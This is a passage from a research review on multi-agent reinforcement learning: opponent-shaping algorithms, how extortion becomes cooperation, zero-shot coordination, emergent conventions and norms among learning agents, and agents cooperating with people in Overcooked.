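LOLA agents still played tit for tat 66.4 per cent of the time and earned −1.17 when they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

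These agents had access to their partner's policy parameters, which a real partner would rarely reveal. When LOLA agents had to estimate the parameters from the partner's moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent. The agents still needed to know the partner's payoffs and how it learned.

A selfish designer would have reason to adopt LOLA. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28, while another naive learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, a second LOLA agent earned −1.04, while a naive learner earned −1.54. An agent that anticipated a LOLA update from its partner, instead of a naive one, gained nothing further, earning −1.17 against LOLA. But these comparisons cover only learners that improve by small steps along a gradient, and Foerster and colleagues expected that a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

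### When both agents try to lead

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) interprets the extra term as a leader's calculation, where a leader is a player who commits to a move knowing that a follower will respond. LOLA replaces the follower's full response with a single learning step. When two LOLA agents meet, each incorrectly treats itself as the leader and the other as a naive follower.

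*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game in which this mistake hurts both players. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. They try to minimise (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y respectively, so each prefers to pedal forwards but both suffer if their efforts clash. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. Each LOLA rider pushes harder because it predicts that the other will ease off, behaviour the paper calls "arrogant". With a step size of 0.1, LOLA riders settle at x + y = 4/3. If both pedal equally hard, each has a loss of 0.44, compared with 0 for naive learners.

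LOLA agents can do worse in Chicken. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) used a version of the game in which two players who both drive straight ahead lose 100 points each, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. The first-order expansion may partly explain this, since Willi and colleagues found that LOLA agents crashed when they used it but swerved when they used the exact formula.

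To fix this, Letcher and colleagues weakened the shaping term near points where the naive updates fall to zero, and whenever it pulled strongly against a more stable update called LookAhead. LookAhead predicts the partner's next learning step but ignores the agent's own influence on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defected, while agents with the weakened shaping term played tit for tat about as well as LOLA. So to cooperate, an agent has to account for its own influence on what its partner learns, as well as predict what the partner will learn.

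Higher-order versions of LOLA are meant to correct this false assumption. A second-order agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA, a third-order agent assumes that its partner is second-order, and so on. Willi and colleagues showed that this series does not always converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, each new level roughly doubles the calculated step.

They avoided the series by training two neural networks, one for each player, until each network produced the right update given the other's. With a large anticipated step, agents using these updates learned a noisy version of tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma and came close to the best possible total reward. But Willi and colleagues also proved that mutually consistent updates can still push the tandem riders away from x + y = 1, so arrogance doesn't come only from a wrong belief about how the partner learns.

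### Learning to shape without a model of the partner

LOLA looks only one learning update ahead, and its second derivatives are noisy when estimated from samples. Lu and colleagues avoided both problems by treating shaping as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem at a higher level. At each move in this higher-level game, their method, M-FOS, chooses a policy for an entire repeated game. The partner then learns from the result, and this repeats for 100 updates. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of policies brings the highest total reward. It needs no formula for how the partner learns, although in the prisoner's dilemma it received both players' current policies as input.

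M-FOS was very good at exploiting other learners. Against a naive learner it earned −0.51 a round, while the naive learner earned −2.14, less than it would have earned by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between defection and a policy that made cooperation just worthwhile. The naive learner adjusted in steps too small to keep up with these switches. When trained with a genetic algorithm, M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but when it was trained with PPO, the two ended close to mutual cooperation.

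The policy that makes cooperation just worthwhile for the other player is a form of extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the simplified game above, suppose A returns cooperation with probability 0.6 and never cooperates after a defection. B loses 1 point with each cooperative move but gets back 1.2 on average, so B does best by always cooperating. B then earns −1.8, slightly better than the −2 for mutual defection, while A earns −0.6. Selfish learning therefore leads B to cooperate even though A gains much more from it.

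Two M-FOS agents trained together did much better, earning −1.01 each and largely playing tit for tat. The order of training mattered, with each agent playing first against naive learners and then increasingly against the other M-FOS agent. Both learned from the rewards, so neither had to work out what the other believed about it, which avoided an endless series of assumptions about each other.

### How extortion can end in cooperation

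Agents that first learned to exploit naive partners can, surprisingly, end up cooperating with each other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They first trained shapers against naive learners, and the shapers learned extortion even when they started from constant defection. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

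With the numbers above, suppose two players each return cooperation with probability 0.6 and never cooperate after a defection. Since each answers only some of the other's cooperative moves, cooperation soon dies out and both earn about −2. But each would still gain by cooperating more, because a cooperative move loses a player 1 point and brings back about 1.2. If one player starts returning cooperation with probability 0.8, that player gains, and the other's cooperative moves then bring back 1.6 points instead of 1.2. Both keep raising this probability until they nearly always return cooperation. Neither can hold out for an unequal share, because each player sets incentives for the other while responding to the other's.

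Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers learned to cooperate only if the training group also included naive learners. Shapers that started from defection and trained only with other shapers kept defecting. Shapers updated their policies only after a long series of games, so they could not observe each other learning during a series, or learn that reciprocity changes a partner's behaviour. Naive learners did update during a series, and training with them moved shapers from constant defection towards extortion. Play between shapers then turned extortion into cooperation.

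The same account explains LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. After one or a few simulated steps, this imagined partner still resembles the real one, which is itself a shaper, so the agent also learns to cooperate with shapers. After many steps, it resembles an ordinary naive learner, and both agents try to extort it. When Meulemans and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of steps, rewards fell. They also trained a new naive learner against one of the policies learned with 20 simulated steps, and the policy extorted it, which shows that the agents had not simply learned to defect.

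They also developed COALA-PG, an algorithm that needs neither the partner's parameters nor second derivatives. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and then updates its policy once, using all of them. A shaper's move in one game therefore affects the partner's behaviour in every later game, and COALA-PG credits the move with the average later reward across the whole batch. By their analysis, M-FOS gives too much weight to the game in progress. The agent is a single network with memory of earlier games, from which it has to infer what kind of partner it faces. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, whereas the same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, later found the same mechanism in agents that adapt within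 a single game.

The approach also worked in a simplified two-player Cleanup. COALA-PG agents attacked each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with a naive partner, they left most of the cleaning to it, but the partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the other methods. The naive partners did not learn from scratch, because that would have taken too long.

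### Shapers that did not train together

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce many of these results before holding a tournament. They closely matched LOLA's scores, with −1.04 for LOLA agents and −1.98 for naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues had not released code for COALA-PG, so Lee and colleagues reconstructed it. Their version learned to shape naive learners but not to cooperate in a mixed group. The mixed-group result, which is central to explaining how extortion becomes cooperation, therefore still lacks an independent replication with COALA-PG. The method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) makes an action more likely when the agent's recent results and the partner's current one are both better than expected, or both worse. It had produced a policy close to tit for tat in the prisoner's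 dilemma, but Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in all six attempts.

The tournament used the standard payoffs, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. M-FOS earned 3.88 a round against a naive learner, which earned 1.08. But against Shaper, a related method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), M-FOS earned only 1.42 and Shaper 1.35. When M-FOS played LOLA, the scores were little better, at 1.66 and 1.53. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, and their shaping strategies were fixed during the tournament, so they could not keep learning from each other, which is how two extortioners become cooperative.

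Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, came first in the prisoner's dilemma with an average of 2.18. It uses a learned rule that adjusts the agent's policy after each match, based only on the agent's own payoffs and observations. By the end of 50 matches, a naive partner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive partner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so DUOS was obtaining cooperation by changing its policy as the partner learned. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their final rounds, but whenever copies met during training, each received the average of their returns. This directly rewarded them for helping each other, so their cooperation is not evidence that selfish shapers learn to cooperate.

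## Conventions and norms that arose between reinforcement learners

Opponent-shaping agents learned reciprocity, which is a way of dealing with one partner at a time. Groups also need shared rules, such as which side of the road to drive on or who may take what. Agents trained from scratch have no language in which to agree on such rules, so they have to arrive at them by acting and watching others. Agents that train together often develop shared rules, but groups that train separately can settle on different ones.

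### Ten levers and a stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. In self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself or with agents that learn alongside it, a pair soon settles on one lever, say the fourth, and scores 1 every time. A pair trained separately may settle on the seventh. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so agents from different pairs match with probability 1/10, and their expected score is 0.1.

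If one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9, self-play agents avoid it because the other nine give 1. They still score 1 with their training partners, but they match a stranger trained in the same way with probability 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. Two strangers would score 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both pick out without agreeing on it beforehand.

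Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, leads agents to this choice. Self-play looks for the two policies with the highest expected score together, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

the average, over all φ in Φ, of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after one such relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the 0.9 lever in place. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now faces a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever still gets 0.9. Training agents this way only requires showing each one its own random relabelling of the game in every episode.

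Hu and colleagues proved that if both designers use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another training method, and that no other stable pair of methods does better. But when an Other-Play agent is paired with a self-play agent, it pulls the 0.9 lever, its partner pulls a different one, and both get nothing. So the designers still need a convention about which training method to use, though a single one could cover many games.

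The researchers then tried Hanabi, a much harder cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Players can also agree on hidden meanings for their hints, and self-play agents invent many. The game's symmetries are the ways of shuffling the colours.

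Hu and colleagues started from SAD, the strongest self-play method for Hanabi at the time. They also used a version with an extra task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each method they trained 12 agents separately, using four network designs, and then paired them with one another.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
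|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good if agents only ever play with their training partners. But one SAD agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, and a separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play prevents codes that depend on a particular colour, but the worst partner trained with SAD and Other-Play still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The card-prediction task, which encourages agents to act on the literal meaning of hints, helped more than Other-Play did on its own, but researchers had designed it specifically for Hanabi. Agents trained with both also did better with humans than a self-play agent did.

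Other-Play has to be given the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning the best response to the one before. Hu and colleagues had tried this, but their agents scored at most 2.5 points with separately trained partners. Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training the whole series at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn the symmetries, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of test to language models.

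### Conventions among agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied 24 agents with different preferences, unlike the two players in the lever game, who want the same thing. Model-free agents repeat what has earned them reward before, instead of planning ahead with a model of their world. The researchers compare this to habit.

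The agents share a field of 685 berry plants, divided equally between five colours at the start of each episode. An agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen much faster when more plants share their colour, so all the agents do best when the whole field is one colour. An agent can change the colour of an unripe plant, but this takes time it could spend eating. It can also zap another agent, which removes the target for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps. Groups of agents have different favourite colours, so they disagree about which one should fill the field, even though they all benefit from settling on one.

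Once the field is a single colour, an agent has little reason to change it. Let F(x) be the speed at which berries ripen when their colour makes up a share x of the field. Suppose an agent can turn a share m of the plants into its favourite colour. Köster and colleagues showed that this doesn't pay as long as the agent values its favourite less than

[F(1) − F(1 − m)] / F(m)

times as much as the dominant colour. If ripening speed grew with the cube of the share, for example, and the agent could convert a tenth of the field, the threshold would be (1 − 0.729)/0.001, or 271. In most of the experiments, agents valued their favourite only twice as much as the others. Agents that started in an all-yellow field largely left it yellow even when every one of them preferred red, so a convention can survive although everyone would like a different one.

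Agents that started with all five colours never got the field to a single colour. When they all had the same favourite, they raised its share to about 58 per cent and then stopped because of the free-rider problem, as each preferred to eat while others planted. When they belonged to four equal groups with different favourites, no colour gained much of a lead, and the agents zapped one another more and ate less. Planting early is risky if too few others will support the same colour, which is the start-up problem.

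A larger group could overcome the start-up problem. In a longer run, 11 of the 24 agents preferred red, and the other groups had five, four and four members. Each group planted its own colour at first, but the agents that preferred blue later began to plant red, followed by those that preferred yellow. Köster and colleagues measure a convention by how far the mix of berries differs from the mix of preferences. If each agent had planted only its favourite colour, red would have made up about 46 per cent of the berries. The agents that switched gave up some berries worth 2 points for a faster supply of berries worth 1 point.

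Chance features of the world also affected the outcome. With four equal groups, the brightest colour became dominant, probably because image-processing networks respond more strongly to bright objects. People use similar cues to coordinate. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, most chose Grand Central Station. The lever game is designed to exclude such cues.

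The agents could not quickly change their convention, a habit they had built up over millions of steps. In one experiment, the researchers trained 12 networks with different colour preferences and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so in some episodes far more players than usual preferred red. The players could have got more reward by working out which preference was most common and settling on that colour for the episode, but they didn't.

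The agents coordinated better when the researchers disabled the zapping beam. An agent can use the beam to drive rivals away from berries as well as to punish them, so giving agents a way to punish doesn't ensure that they will use it to enforce a shared rule.

### How a useless taboo helped

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied how agents learn to uphold norms, particularly "silly rules", which people enforce even though breaking them does no direct harm. An example is a rule about what colour to wear to a funeral. It seems that a group would do better without having to enforce such rules.

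In the experiment, eight agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't have to compete for them. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent becomes ill, and every berry it eats from then on is worth only 1 point. By then it has usually eaten many others, so it has trouble learning which berry was responsible.

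Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the agent that fires it and 35 from the agent it hits. In some conditions, eating a forbidden berry changes the eater's colour, a mark that only the other agents can see. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removes the mark. The group still loses 20 points each time, the value of five healthy berries.

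The researchers compared three sets of rules: one forbade no berries, one forbade only the poisonous berry, and one forbade both the poisonous berry and a harmless one, with the same mark and punishment for eating either.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When the berry was taboo, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that began to avoid the berry. The taboo helped because it made the bad consequence of eating the berry come sooner. An agent that was likely to lose 35 points soon after eating the berry could learn to avoid it without ever finding out that it was poisonous.

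Adding the harmless berry to the forbidden list reduced the time agents spent poisoned. Later in training, the agents ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though there were twice as many kinds to avoid. Their punishment also stayed more accurate. Some groups with only one taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents, but groups with two did not.

The benefit to the group's total reward was more limited. When the researchers divided training into ten stages, the group with the extra taboo earned reliably more only in the third and fourth. The advantage tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry and a slower-acting poison, but it did not rise steadily with any of these.

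In a follow-up, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explained the result by a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. An agent chases and hits a marked agent in the same way whichever rule that agent broke, so practice enforcing one rule carries over to others, but agents must learn to obey separately for each berry. The silly rule produces more violators to practise on, so punishment becomes faster and more certain, which helps all the agents learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

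To test this explanation, the researchers took agents from different points in training and put each one alone in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. The agents could not learn during the test, so their behaviour showed what they already knew. Agents from groups with two taboos learned faster to punish marked agents and to avoid the poison. Among groups with only the useful taboo, agents that punished more early in training were less inclined to eat the poison later, with a correlation of −0.86. With both taboos the correlation was −0.46, which could be due to chance because there were only 15 groups. The evidence that the extra taboo helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped through practice.

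The result depends on agents having to learn how to punish. If punishing were a ready-made move, as in a payoff table, they would have nothing to practise. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present this as an advantage of studying agents that learn from scratch, according to DeepMind's account of the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). By the same reasoning, agents that already knew how to enforce rules would probably gain much less from a silly rule.

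The experiment also left out two of the hardest questions about norms: how agents come to punish violations when punishing is a social dilemma, as it usually is, and how they decide what to forbid. Here an agent earned 15 points for punishing, almost as much as four berries were worth, and the researchers chose which berries were forbidden.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents' own behaviour determine the rules in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agent needs only a public record of sanctions and does not need to know what others earn, unlike the agents in Cleanup and Harvest whose rewards modelled guilt or envy. The record shows what an agent saw each time it could have zapped another, and whether it did. Drivers' honking and customers' one-star reviews create a similar record.

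Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of another agent. The agent also has an incentive to punish along with the group. It receives a bonus, α, for zapping an agent that its classifier gives at least a 50% chance of being punished, and a penalty, β, for zapping any other agent. In the main experiments, β was twice as large as α. An agent that doesn't zap receives neither.

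The classifier can turn a weak tendency into a rule. Its training gives punished and unpunished encounters the same total weight, even though punishment is rarer. Suppose agents meet grey and red players equally often and, by chance, zap 6 per cent of the grey ones and 2 per cent of the red ones. Grey players then make up 75 per cent of the punished encounters and 49 per cent of the unpunished ones, so an accurate classifier gives grey a score of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.49), or about 0.6. Every agent now earns a bonus for zapping grey players, although the group had zapped only 6 per cent of them. Agents then zap grey players more often, which makes the pattern clearer, and players learn to avoid being grey.

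Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in a version of the berry-planting game with three colours. Half the agents preferred red berries, half preferred green, and none preferred blue. Each player took on the colour it had last planted and turned grey after eating for a while without planting, so the others could recognise free-riders. The researchers also used a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, in which no apples grow if the group removes both kinds equally.

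In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did, so the improvement came from a change in whom they zapped. Players who kept planting the dominant colour were less likely to be punished than those who planted another colour or nothing, which gave everyone a reason to do the same.

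The same process can support a bad norm. If agents happen to plant many blue berries early and punish those who plant nothing, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved. Some groups settled on blue, though all their members would have preferred red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the method might produce only harmful or very unfair norms.

These norms also needed some help from the designers. The researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in the Cleanup game, the group's reward rose early and then fell, possibly because once a group has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as disapproved. Agents that could learn only from the sanctions they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the public record.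 The researchers also built in the motivation to punish disapproved behaviour, though they didn't specify which behaviour that was.

### Working out the rules by reasoning

People often learn a norm from a few examples, without punishment or millions of attempts. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, argue that this is because people assume there are rules and try to work out what they are. Their agents begin with 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations, such as requiring cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. Each agent assumes that the others want apples but may also be following shared rules.

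It then uses Bayes' rule, which says how to change a belief in light of evidence:

new odds of the rule = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if the rule holds / chance of the behaviour if it doesn't)

Suppose an agent assigns a prohibition a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. It then sees another agent walk past an apple in someone else's territory, which is three times as likely if the prohibition holds as if it doesn't. After three such observations the odds are 27 to 19, a probability of 59 per cent. After six, the probability is about 97 per cent. The agents that learned by watching obeyed a rule once they were at least 95 per cent sure of it.

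In a world that combined features of Harvest and Cleanup, a new Bayesian agent watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Tan say that model-free methods need millions. But the Bayesian agent started with a list of possible rules, a reasonably accurate model of the world, a full view of what everyone did and a built-in preference for obeying rules. A model-free learner spends much of its training learning to see, move and collect apples.

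The agent also believed too many rules. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real ones on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. Because the others cleaned the river regularly, it never saw anyone move while the water was more than 55 per cent polluted, and concluded that moving then was forbidden. But it doubted a real rule, that a farmer must pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. An agent that only watches others can't easily tell whether they are failing to follow a rule or the rule doesn't exist, so the learner gave this one an average probability of only 0.4.

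Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with new ones to see whether the rules would last. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. This was partly because each obligation applied to one role, and a newcomer had only one older agent in that role to learn from. When three agents started without established rules, each tried out possible rules and took the others' behaviour as evidence, and they gradually came to agree. Many of the resulting rules had no useful function. The agents never punished each other, so silly rules can also arise just because agents are too ready to see rules in each other's behaviour.

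This approach challenges the idea that researchers should build in as little as possible. A little knowledge of what rules look like seems to greatly reduce the experience that agents need. Someone has to write the list of possible rules, but Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply that knowledge instead.

### When agents disagree about fairness

Separately trained agents can fail to cooperate even when all of them want to. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, used an unequal version of the concert game:

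| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A designer who wants to maximise the total payoff will train an agent to choose Bach, which gives 5 points in total against 4 for Stravinsky. One who cares most about the worse-off player will train an agent to choose Stravinsky, which gives that player 2 points instead of 1. If the two agents meet, both get 0 in every round, although both would do better under either plan. Choosing between the two by a coin toss that both players can see would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. That maximises the product of their payoffs, which is a third reasonable standard of fairness. In an equal version of the game, with payoffs of 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, all impartial standards recommend the coin toss, so the problem doesn't arise if the players can use one.

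Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA and with a version of tit for tat that can pursue any chosen standard of fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the unequal concert game and an unequal version of the Coin Game, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same idea of fairness, and much worse with those that had a different one. In the unequal Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. So success in the prisoner's dilemma, which much of the work on opponent shaping relied on, doesn't show that agents can cope with partners whose ideas of fairness differ from their own.

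The proposed remedy was to give an agent several acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of its standards. Agents like this failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. If the row player accepts either standard and the column player insists on Stravinsky, they end up at Stravinsky, and the row player gets 2 points instead of the 4 it would get from Bach. Each designer therefore has a reason to build an agent that insists on the standard it prefers, and if both do, their agents go back to scoring nothing.

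## How agents trained only with each other fared with strangers and people

Separately trained agents are strangers to each other, but they have learned from the same rewards in the same way, whereas people bring habits from outside the game. From 2019, researchers tested whether agents that cooperated well with their training partners could also cooperate with people and with agents unlike themselves, and at first they mostly couldn't. Fixing this required training agents on data about people in some games but not in others.

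### Cooking with people

Programs that had learned by playing against themselves beat experts at Go and StarCraft without practising against a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a weaker opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that prepared for a perfect one, but when two players share a reward, one player's mistake hurts both. In their example, an agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points because it expects its partner to make the best reply. The partner does something else, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

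The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points. Each of five small kitchens poses a different problem. In one, the cooks can walk round a central counter in either direction, but they block each other if they choose opposite directions. In another, a counter separates them, so neither can make and serve a soup alone.

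Some agents trained by self-play, some in a small population of agents that learned together, and some with a model of a person. To build this model, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of them to train a network to predict a player's next move, a method called behavioural cloning. They used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for a person during tests. In most kitchens, agents that trained with the human model from the start let it do all the work, so the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model.

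The agents that had trained only with each other scored far lower with the stand-in person than they did among themselves, and they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both of the others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. That analysis excluded games in which people ignored the task or mainly tested how the agent would react. When those games were included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = .06).

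The self-play agents failed because they had settled on one way of doing things. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, but the stand-in couldn't adapt, which may explain why the self-play agents did better with people.

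The human model also moved more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with it exposed the learner to a wider range of situations. That variety, rather than the model's resemblance to a person, might explain the benefit. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested that training one agent on many different kitchens might make self-play effective.

### Varied partners

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that agents could learn to work with people without any human data. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play so that the agents settled on different habits. They kept three versions of each: one from before training, one that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. A new agent then learned to play with all 96 versions.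 These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

The unskilled partners mattered most. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with and without these early versions in the training pool.

| Test partner | Trained with finished partners only | Trained with all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a person | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 6.9 | 11.2 |
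| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further gain. When paired with the model of a person, an agent trained with a pool built from 4 agents made 8.4 deliveries. Building the pool from 32 agents raised this to 10.6, and building it from 128 raised it only to 10.8.

In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other kind of agent, including one trained with a human model (p < .001). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the human-model agent (p = .047). One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

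However, the human-model agent was a fairly weak baseline. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data for training, about a third as much as Carroll and colleagues had used. The resulting agents were comparable to the 2019 ones, better in three kitchens and worse in two. The study therefore shows that training with varied partners can help more than a small amount of human data, but not how much a larger amount would have helped. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining varied partners with human data.

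Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with partners that differed in skill and habits but all had the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can cause problems with people. In a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every training partner makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. The paper adds training partners with other preferences, but the designer then has to anticipate what people might want.

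Training with partners that are all good at every task can also leave an agent unable to do the tasks a new partner neglects. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with a partner that loaded the pot but never started it cooking. Neither the self-play agent nor the Fictitious Co-Play agent ever started it. The self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times per game on average and served nothing. An agent trained by the paper's own method, PopPlay, served 0.72 soups per game, which is still poor. The difference was clearer with a partner that served soup but never fetched an onion. The PopPlay agent put about five onions in the pot per game, and the self-play agent put in none.

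Other researchers have chosen training partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to hold conventions that didn't work with one another. Four agents played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, and only the agent trained with such partners scored higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = .045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used partners that played badly in many different ways. Its agents scored higher with 40 people than rival agents did, and collided with them less often.

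### Varied kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the suggestion to train agents in many kitchens. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents by self-play, with a new kitchen in each game. An agent that always works in the same kitchen can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button, but if the kitchen keeps changing, it has to learn to find an onion and take it to a pot. It also learns to keep out of the other cook's way, because that is useful in almost every kitchen.

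Agents trained in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored 0 in all 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues also ran a study with 80 people in two of the original five kitchens. The rival agents had trained in these kitchens, but Jha and colleagues' agent had never encountered them. It still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play. It scored lower than E3T, the best single-kitchen method, but people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Adapting to people who played badly may have lowered its score. Carroll and colleagues' guess was therefore largely right, and self-play could produce a good partner for people if the surroundings varied enough.

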